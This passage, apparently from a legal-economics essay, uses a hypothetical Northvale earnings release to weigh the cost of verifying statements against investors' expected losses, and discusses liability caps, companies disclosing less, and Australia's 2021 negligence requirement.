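Erickson judges each of these rules by whether it makes a company liable for the falsehoods it could have prevented at a reasonable cost. Preventing Northvale's false sentence would have cost little. Suppose that asking the account managers costs $1,000 a quarter, and that if nobody asks them, one quarterly release in 1,000 would contain a false statement of this kind. If buyers lose $45 million each time, the expected loss from not asking is $45,000 a quarter.

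That figure overstates the harm because the people who sold those buyers their shares at $50 avoided the same loss. Investors as a whole lose less, through worse prices and weaker trust in what companies publish. If the true harm were a tenth of the buyers' losses, it would be $4,500 a quarter, and the question would still be well worth asking.

Northvale would weigh the cost of precautions against its own expected payout. If it had to repay buyers in full every time, it would have reason to spend up to $45,000 a quarter to avoid harm worth $4,500. A $25 million cap would lower that limit to $25,000, which is still too much, although the real payout would be lower because many buyers would never sue. If buyers typically recovered 2.5% of their losses, as in the best recent year for settlements, the expected payout would be $1,125, barely more than the cost of asking. The right cap is therefore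 probably well below 1% of market value, as long as buyers can collect it without years of litigation.

Northvale could also avoid liability by saying less. Its earnings release did not have to include the sentence about large customers, and a cautious lawyer would delete it. Investors would lose useful information if companies dropped statements they had checked, but much less if companies dropped only those that a model had copied from last quarter and nobody had verified. This is a strong reason for any new legal claim to include a defence for checked statements and to cover only specific facts about the present, leaving forecasts and opinions under the existing rules.

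Listed companies in Australia still publish results and forecasts even though investors can sue without proving intent, which is some evidence that companies elsewhere would not stop either. But the Australian parliament thought the risk of companies disclosing less was serious enough to add a negligence requirement in 2021.
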